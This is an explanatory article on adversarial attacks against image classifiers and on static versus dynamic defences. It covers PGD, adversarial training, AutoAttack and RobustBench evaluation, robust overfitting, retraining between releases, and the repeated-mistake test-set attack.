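# Static and dynamic defences against iterative gradient attacks

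## How gradient attacks work and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. If an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, a network that labelled it correctly may mislabel it, often with high confidence. More than 3,000 papers had already been written on such attacks and defences against them when Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues presented *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences.

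Most defences are static. Engineers train a network to withstand attacks, then freeze its parameters (the numbers it has learned) and use the same network on every test input. A dynamic defence responds to test inputs by changing the inputs, the parameters or both. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) argues that static defences have a built-in weakness, because an attacker can keep revising an input against a model that never changes.

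Researchers disagree about whether dynamic defences fix this weakness, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure robustness. A defence can score well because it is strong or because the attack used to test it was poorly executed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### The classifier and the attacker

A classifier is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input (for an image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and θ stands for the parameters. It outputs one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts θ to lower a loss function L(f(x; θ), y), which measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss.

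The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x and succeeds if the model's prediction for x + δ differs from the true label y. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no feature may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation may not exceed ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Colour values have 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up to eight levels in either direction.

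These budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. They are also a simplification, because a real attacker may have other options, such as putting a conspicuous sticker on a road sign. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

How well an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the details of the defence, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be full scores or just the predicted label. In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target's internals computes a perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, and submits the result to the target. This often works, because different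 networks tend to share weaknesses, but it is usually weaker than attacking the target directly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network for robustness. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

Evaluations normally assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model but not necessarily everything about its surroundings. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, for instance, the attacker perturbs each test image but can't choose which images are in the test set.

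### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse of this field is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is an iterative gradient attack, meaning that it improves a perturbation step by step, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ; θ), y)) ]

Here xₜ is the perturbed input after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per feature, and the entry's sign gives the direction in which a small change to that feature raises the loss. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, discarding its size. The step size α sets how far each feature moves. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest permitted point, so that no feature is more than ε from its original value; for images, pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack starts from the original input or from a random point within the budget. For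 an ℓ2 budget, the gradient divided by its length replaces the sign.

(The word "descent" is a little confusing, since the attack climbs. It descends on the negative of the loss.)

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. PGD in effect takes many small FGSM steps, with a correction after each.

A small linear classifier shows how a gradient attack works. It has three features with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no bias term. Its score is the weighted sum of the features, and a positive score is correct. The input (0.28, 0.06, 0.20) scores 0.56 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.60, so it is classified correctly. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, in steps of 0.1. Any sensible loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker increases the loss by lowering the features with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight.

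| Step | Input | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.28, 0.06, 0.20) | 0.60 | correct |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.16, 0.10) | 0.25 | correct |
| 2 | (0.08, 0.26, 0.00) | −0.10 | error |

Each step lowers the classifier's score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. After two steps, every feature has changed by its full budget of 0.2, and the projection would undo any further movement. The score is then 0.60 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.10, which is the true worst case because no permitted perturbation can lower it further.

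Random noise would do much worse. If each of the three features moves up or down by the full 0.2, only one of the eight possible combinations produces an error. An image has thousands of features, so the chance of picking the right combination at random is negligible, whereas the gradient gives it directly.

A linear classifier is unusually easy to attack because its gradient points the same way everywhere, so a single FGSM step of 0.2 would have reached the same answer. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves. The attacker has to recompute it after every step and may get stuck at a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than elsewhere within the budget. To test how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar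 losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients of the loss. That conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks with well-behaved gradients but fails badly for others.

### Adversarial training

The same paper gave the standard statement of adversarial training, the main static defence. The aim is to find

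min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem: find the permitted perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the trainer's: find parameters for which even that perturbation does little harm. In practice the trainer alternates between the two. For each batch of training images the procedure runs PGD against the current parameters, and then takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

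If the trainer could solve the inner maximisation exactly and drive the loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation of the training images would fool the model. However, PGD only approximates the maximum, and the loss is averaged only over the training data, so a low loss does not guarantee robustness. Adversarial training also needs larger networks than ordinary training, because a decision boundary that stays far enough from every image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes.

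Adversarial training works better than any other defence tried at scale. On the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 entry at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a network adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. A network with ordinary training and no defence gets 94.78% and 0.0%.

### Why measured robustness is only an upper bound

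A robustness evaluation would ideally measure the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard for ℓp budgets, even with a single-layer network, so evaluators instead run an attack and report the share of inputs on which it fails, called the robust accuracy against that attack.

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that input, but an attack that finds none may have been too weak. In the linear example, an evaluator who stopped after one step would have seen a score of 0.25 and recorded the input as robust. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the model's real robust accuracy.

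*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) analyses a failure that shows how loose the upper bound can be. When a model assigns a probability very near 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A defender can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged and does not improve the model. Spoiling the gradient without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. One network in the paper's tests kept 89.48% accuracy against a PGD variant that used cross-entropy, but 0.00% against the same algorithm with a different loss.

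### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's response was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. They are, in order:

- **APGD-CE.** Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points among its 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. This version uses the cross-entropy loss.
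- **APGD-T.** The same algorithm, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the gap between the correct and the target logit by the spread among the leading logits. Rescaling the logits cancels out, so the trick with the large constant no longer works.
- **FAB-T.** This attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, repeatedly approximating the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moving towards it.
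- **Square Attack.** A black-box search that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it directly.

Each attack runs only on the inputs that survived the earlier ones, and an input counts toward a model's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the sequence to 49 deterministic models from published papers. In all but one case they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

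In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) removed AutoAttack's four attacks one at a time and found that the two Auto-PGD attacks accounted for nearly all of its success against ordinary robust models. On one network, APGD-CE succeeded on 28.6% of test images, and adding APGD-T raised this to 32.2%. The other two attacks added no further successes but increased the number of model evaluations per image from about 1,400 to nearly 6,700. Square Attack did help on a model with obfuscated gradients, where it raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

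Accuracy under AutoAttack, as under any attack, is only an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that adds a dummy class for each real class, trains the network to assign perturbed images to the dummy class, and maps that class back to the real one at the end. AutoAttack pushes an image away from its correct class, most easily into the matching dummy class, which the defence still counts as correct. The defence's measured robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack, but fell to 29.52% under an attack that pushed images away from both classes together. A fixed sequence of attacks such as AutoAttack cannot fully replace this kind of adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

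### What RobustBench ranks and what it excludes

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers under fixed budgets. It ranks models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a harder version with a hundred classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). The ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255. RobustBench separately ranks models on natural corruptions such as blur and noise, without an attacker. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

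For each model, the RobustBench table gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest from any accepted evaluation. The table ranks models by this last figure. In April 2026, MeanSparse had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranked second because a more specific attack had lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should not beat attacks that do, and when it does, something is probably wrong with the gradients. In the case that prompted the warning, running Square Attack from 30 starting points lowered a model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

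The benchmark accepts only models that meet three conditions. First, a model's gradients must not be zero almost everywhere, because PGD cannot work without them. Second, the model must always give the same output for the same input, because randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and robust accuracy then has no single obvious definition. Third, it must not run an optimisation loop during prediction, because a gradient attack would have to differentiate through every iteration, which is very difficult or extremely compute-intensive.

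Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues defend these rules by arguing that defences which break them often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) supports this concern. It combined gradient-masking networks into randomised ensembles that came close to the best known accuracy under AutoAttack but had almost none under adaptive attacks. However, the third rule excludes most dynamic defences, because they optimise at test time. Croce and colleagues acknowledged the resulting bias and said they would lift the restrictions once there was a reliable standard test. Until then, each dynamic defence needs its own evaluation, and the quality of these evaluations varies enormously.

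### AutoAttack as a source of transfer attacks

A researcher who can't easily run AutoAttack through a dynamic defence may run it on the static network underneath and submit the resulting images to the full system. This shortcut has caused particular trouble because most of the images may never have been perturbed, even though the test looks like a strong transfer attack.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example or when the model already misclassifies the original. This is harmless when measuring the static network, but it is a serious defect when the returned images are used for a transfer attack on the dynamic defence. Suppose that the static network classifies 85% of clean images correctly and 54% under AutoAttack. Then only 31% of the images come back altered. The dynamic defence receives the other 69% clean, and every one that it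 classifies correctly counts as an attack it has withstood. The altered images are not ideal either, because AutoAttack stops altering an image once the static network misclassifies it. Many may lie just past the static network's decision boundary, where a slight change in the model is enough to restore the correct classification.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) tested SODEF, a defence that adds a layer whose output comes from solving a differential equation for each input. The underlying static network had a robust accuracy of 53.9% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With images transferred from AutoAttack, SODEF appeared to reach 60.9%. The researchers then used Auto-PGD to push the static network's loss as high as possible on every image, and tested SODEF on all the perturbed images, whether or not they had fooled the static network.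 SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the static network's. The ℓ2 results were similar, with 59.1% for the static network, an apparent 66.8% for SODEF on the AutoAttack images, and 58.2% for SODEF on the Auto-PGD images.

They advise also transferring perturbations that fail on the surrogate, since an image that almost fools it may well fool the target. RobustBench lists a larger version of SODEF, which scores 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once evaluators add Auto-PGD perturbations from the static network it extends. That static network scores 66.56% on its own.

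## Why robustness on training data does not carry over to test-time attacks

A network can resist nearly every attack on its training images and still fail on half of the attacked test images. People who cite this gap as strong evidence against static defences tend to conflate three claims. The first is that robust accuracy is lower on new images than on training images. The second is that training covers one kind of perturbation, and an attacker may use another. The third is that the attacker works after training has ended, against parameters that no longer change. Only the third is about frozen parameters. More data might fix the drop on new images, and a wider choice of training attacks might fix the gaps in coverage, without extra computation at test time.

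### Robust accuracy on new images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network until it fitted the whole training set even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the same method reached about 90% on attacked test images, with a fairly small gap between training and test accuracy. They suspected that robust accuracy needs more training data than ordinary accuracy, and proved this in a simple case.

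The case has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs with d features. The centres of the classes are μ and −μ, where μ is a vector of length √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. Each input is its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise:

x = y·μ + σ·z, with z drawn from N(0, I)

The noise level σ can be as high as a small constant times d^(1/4). At that noise level, when there are many features, each one is mostly noise, so a classifier has to combine them.

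One labelled example is enough for good ordinary accuracy. Given an example x with label y, a linear classifier can use w = y·x as its weights and predict the sign of the weighted sum for each new input. The class centre contributes about d to the correct side of that sum, while the noise contributes on the order of σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d. With high probability, the classifier therefore misclassifies at most 1% of inputs.

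Robustness is harder because the weights also contain noise. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After one training example, a typical weight has size σ, so the attacker can lower a score of about d by roughly εσd, which is enough to change the prediction once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The classifier is then robust if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

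Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, and that no learning algorithm can reduce the number by more than a logarithmic factor. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to random guessing. Doubling ε quadruples the number of examples needed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so √d is about 55, though this gives only a rough sense of scale because the theorem leaves its constants open.

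The lower bound holds even for a very limited attacker, who uses one fixed perturbation per class and never looks at the classifier. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply from training to test even when the attacker takes no gradient steps against the frozen model. The drop comes from having too little information about the classes, and a dynamic defence would also have to get the missing information, perhaps from the test inputs.

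The severity of the shortage depends on the data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes small perturbations, so one example is again enough, although there is no such easy fix for colour photographs.

### Robust overfitting

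*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked training and test performance during adversarial training. Training for longer rarely harms test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but here it greatly reduced accuracy on attacked test images. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with cuts to the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Its error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Error on clean test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so an engineer who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

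The same thing happened on every dataset tested. The table gives robust test error under ℓ∞ attacks. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues used the same kind of PGD attack for testing as for training, so the networks had fitted the particular training images, not merely adapted to a weak attack. The remedy that took the least computation was to stop training early. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 42.3%, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that the field regarded as a substantial advance. Penalties on large weights and various distortions of the training images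 did no better than early stopping. Only more data clearly helped further. On a smaller network, early stopping alone gave 46.7% error, and adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier reduced this to 40.2%.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because researchers have since learned to generate more training data. For the WideResNet-28-10 network, RobustBench lists 59.53% robust accuracy for a 2019 entry that used extra unlabelled images, 63.38% for a 2021 entry that used 100 million synthetic images, and 67.31% for a 2023 entry that used 20 million images from a better generator.

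*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison, using vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The network had 56.85% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.77% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. With that much data and no early stopping, tripling the training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.52%. These results support the diagnosis of Schmidt and colleagues that a shortage of data accounts for a large part of the drop on new images.

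### Perturbations that training did not cover

Adversarial training lowers the loss inside one perturbation set, but its objective does not control what the network does outside that set. For the small linear classifier from the previous section, a budget of 0.15 gives a worst possible score of 0.60 − 0.15 × 3.5 = 0.075 on the example input, so no perturbation within that budget changes the prediction. At a budget of 0.2, the worst score falls to 0.60 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.10, so an attack can change the prediction.

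Changing the norm changes the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the set for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the set for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 each include perturbations that the other excludes. The ℓ2 budget lets the attacker move a single colour value by half its range, far more than 8/255. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by 8/255 at once, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

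Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how far robustness carries over. They trained one CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested both on 12 attack types. StAdv shifts the positions of pixels slightly, ReColor alters the colours, and others add effects such as artificial snow. A selection of the results:

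| Attack at test time | Accuracy, trained on ℓ2 | Accuracy, trained on ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 29.38% | 50.98% |
| Glitch | 80.30% | 75.94% |
| ReColor | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| Snow | 24.59% | 36.79% |
| Pixel | 14.99% | 20.57% |
| StAdv | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| Worst of all 12 | 0.10% | 1.31% |

In the last row, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all 12 attacks on it. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks also withstands ℓ2 attacks fairly well, and Glitch has little effect on either network. But an attacker who can choose among all 12 attacks would fool either network on almost every image. One could reasonably exclude artificial snow, since it is far from the imperceptible changes that ℓp budgets represent. StAdv is harder to exclude, and it is nearly enough to defeat both networks by itself.

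Training can partly prepare a model for unknown attacks. Dai and colleagues proved that a model's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of two distances, plus a sampling term that shrinks with more images. Each distance is the furthest that one of the attacks can move the logits, averaged over the images. They therefore penalised the largest logit movement that the training attack can cause. In one run with a strong penalty, accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, although the network had trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and training took about twice as long.

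That gain against one attack is impressive, but in the 12-attack test, a weaker penalty raised the ℓ2 network's worst-case accuracy only from 0.10% to 5.94%. The theorem doesn't guarantee more, because one of its two distances is how far the logits move under the unseen attack, which nobody can measure before knowing the attack.

### Attacks on parameters that no longer change

During adversarial training, each PGD run attacks parameters that the next training step will change. After release the parameters are fixed, so an attacker can take more steps, restart from other points, switch to another loss and keep whichever attacks succeed. Wang and colleagues regard this as the built-in weakness of static defences.

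The strong version of their argument is flawed because the training objective already lets the attacker move last. Its inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation against fixed parameters. If an input has no adversarial example within the budget, as with the linear classifier at a budget of 0.15, no number of iterations will find one. Fixed parameters are therefore a weakness only on inputs that do have an adversarial example within the budget, and the number of such inputs must be determined empirically.

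*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents the CIFAR-10 network that leads RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack for their largest vision transformer, but they measured this themselves and RobustBench does not list the network. In both cases the images are new to the network and the attacker has full access to its frozen parameters. As far as anyone has been able to show, robustness learned from fixed data therefore protects a frozen model on almost three quarters of images at this budget.

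It also leaves many inputs unprotected. Attacks still lower the RobustBench leader's accuracy by 20 points. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench's top entry scores 75.22% on clean images and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the most robust network in *VanillaBench* scores 62.12% under AutoAttack. Its robustness also comes with lower clean accuracy, 78.80% compared with 93.58% for an undefended reference.

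If frozen parameters were an open-ended weakness, greater effort by the attacker should keep driving these figures down. For plain adversarially trained networks it hardly does. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a 40-step PGD attack, which is far cheaper than AutoAttack, leaves accuracy only about one point higher. The figures move much more for defences that bolt something onto a trained network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert operators that suppress small deviations of a network's internal features from their mean. The more specific attack that cost MeanSparse first place on CIFAR-10 replaces these operators with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called BPDA, and then runs Auto-PGD. It also lowered the scores of two other MeanSparse networks:

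| Original network | Original accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the network ended up slightly worse than without the addition. The ImageNet figure of 62.12%, up from 59.56% for the original network, is also a MeanSparse result under AutoAttack and probably deserves the same suspicion.

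### How far scaling can close the gap

Perhaps the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 only call for larger networks and still more images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss, one of which has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

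where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The fits suggested that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, had too many for its data. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images with the same amount of computation reached 71.59%, about a point higher.

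The long-range forecast is worse, because robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors of the time, whereas the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. This compute estimate is not very reliable, since it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues shows that a different design can add about a percentage point, but nobody has shown a gain close to 15 points.

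To investigate why perfect data would not lead to perfect accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong. If the three people would have got all the other images right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four people gave the original label and none gave it with high confidence. Some of these images had become ambiguous. Others clearly showed the wrong kind of object, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The usual assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 doesn't change the true label therefore fails for about 7% of the test set, at least when the attack targets a network this robust. The exact share is uncertain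 because three colleagues are a very small panel.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Better training or test-time computation might fix the network's remaining errors, which affect about one valid image in five. The invalid images no longer show the original object, so it makes little sense to expect any defence to recover it.

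### Retraining between releases

A defender who wants a static model at test time can still replace it occasionally. Dai and colleagues define a goal for such a defender as new attacks become known. For a grace period after each discovery, the model may have a fairly high loss against the new attack. After that, its loss under the worst known attack must fall below a stricter limit. Their method, continual robust training, starts with ordinary adversarial training on one attack and then fine-tunes the network for 10 epochs whenever another appears.

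Fine-tuning on only the newest attack works badly because the network forgets the earlier ones. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 network over a sequence of four attacks. The last row is for a network that went through the same sequence, but its fine-tuning also drew on the earlier attacks, favouring those that still caused the most errors, and every stage included the penalty on logit movement.

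| Latest training attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| StAdv | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% | 5.87% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% | 7.74% |
| ReColor | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% | 2.49% |
| ReColor, with both changes | 68.14% | 58.50% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% |

Plain fine-tuning leaves the network almost as vulnerable as it was at the start. StAdv accuracy rises to 54.5% when the network trains on that attack, but falls to 3.93% two updates later. With both changes, the network keeps most of what it has learned. The whole sequence of updates took about 27 hours of training. Training a network from scratch on the worst of all four attacks for each image took 61 hours and gave slightly better worst-case accuracy (37.44%). Training from scratch also did better on CIFAR-100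 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Retraining is therefore a credible defence against new types of perturbation. Each update in the improved sequence took around three hours, though a real defender would first have to notice the new attack and work out how to reproduce it. Retraining also sacrifices some robustness to any single attack. The final network had 36.39% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while a network of the same design trained only on those attacks had about 51%.

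Retraining protects much less against an attacker who targets the current release. Once an update ships, the parameters are fixed again, and the accuracies above are already for an attacker who starts afresh against the updated network. Some saved adversarial examples may stop working after an update, but the attacker can replace them with another PGD run, often a few dozen gradient steps per image, while the defender's next update takes hours.

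## Repeating one mistake against a fixed model

An attacker may be able to succeed without gradients or perturbations by finding one input that a deployed model already gets wrong and submitting it repeatedly. Robust accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because a benchmark tests each image once and averages the results. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that no fixed model can withstand such an attacker, and that models will have to keep changing after deployment.

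His argument starts from the standard machine learning assumption that test inputs are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data and none depends on the others. Research on adversarial perturbations relaxes the "identical" part, since perturbed images differ slightly from natural ones, but mostly keeps the "independent" part, because the benchmark still determines which images are used.

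Whether a real attacker can exploit this depends largely on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow compares a guarded entrance that uses face recognition with an online detector of faked images. An attacker who keeps returning to the entrance in different patterned glasses risks arrest, while one who uploads fakes from anonymous accounts risks almost nothing and needs only one to pass.

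### The test-set attack

The simplest case is the test-set attack, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) described in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the model gets one wrong, then uses all remaining queries to resubmit that image, because a deterministic model will repeat the mistake every time.

Let r be the model's error rate on natural inputs and m the number of queries. The first error takes 1/r queries on average. The remaining m − 1/r queries are all errors, so the error rate under attack is roughly

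(m − 1/r) / m

Goodfellow's example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of r = 0.02 and an attacker who makes m = 10,000 queries, the size of the test set. The attacker needs about 50 trials to find a mistake and then repeats it on the remaining 9,950 queries. Counting the first mistake, the error rate under attack is 99.51% for a model that scores 98% on the benchmark.

Keeping the error rate under attack at 5% would require an average wait of 9,500 queries, or an r of about 0.0001. Goodfellow doubts that this is possible for many tasks, because some inputs are so ambiguous that even an ideal classifier would err more often.

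The real requirement is about ten times stricter, because the formula assumes that every attacker waits exactly the average time. A lucky attacker finds a mistake early and causes thousands of errors, while an unlucky one can't cause fewer than zero, so the two don't cancel out. For the exact average, note that query j is an error if the attacker has found a mistake by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)^j. Averaging this over all m queries gives

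1 − (1 − r) · (1 − (1 − r)^m) / (r · m)

| Natural error rate | Average wait | Error under attack, simple formula | Error under attack, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0105% | 9,500 | 5% | 38% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | below zero | 4.8% |

The simple formula works well when the wait is short compared with m, but it fails where a defender would want to use it. A 5% limit actually requires an r of about 0.00001, or one error per 100,000 images. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to confirm a rate that low. For any r above zero, both formulas approach 100% as m grows. For this reason, Goodfellow thinks that lowering the ordinary error rate, as Gilmer and colleagues had recommended, is not enough.

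### Why fixed defences do not stop repetition

Adversarial training tends to make finding a mistake slightly easier because it lowers accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of them, so an attacker would find a mistake after about 16 images, compared with 19 for the undefended network. Adversarial training does help if the attacker has white-box access and also perturbs the images, but the attacker still needs only about four attempts, compared with one for the undefended network. More visible changes can also work without white-box access. Gilmer and colleagues drew randomly oriented lines across handwritten digits, and a median of six queries was enough to fool the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained.

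Certified bounds don't help either, because they guarantee only that a prediction stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, and that prediction can be wrong.

A model that can abstain, or decline to answer, may have a lower r, but the formula still applies. If the model declined nine in ten of the inputs it would have misclassified, r would fall from 0.02 to 0.002. The attacker would then need 500 queries to find a mistake, and the error rate over 10,000 queries would still be 95%.

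The attack is much weaker when the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. As a rough estimate, Goodfellow divides r by the number of classes. With ten classes this makes little difference, but in speech recognition every possible sentence is a class, and the attacker may never find the required mistake by chance.

Goodfellow considers a classifier that draws each answer from fixed probabilities that depend on the input. Because it might label a misclassified image correctly next time, the attacker has to estimate how often each image fails and then concentrate on the one that fails most often. Goodfellow concludes that randomness can lower the long-run error rate to 50% at best, unless the natural error rate is exactly zero.

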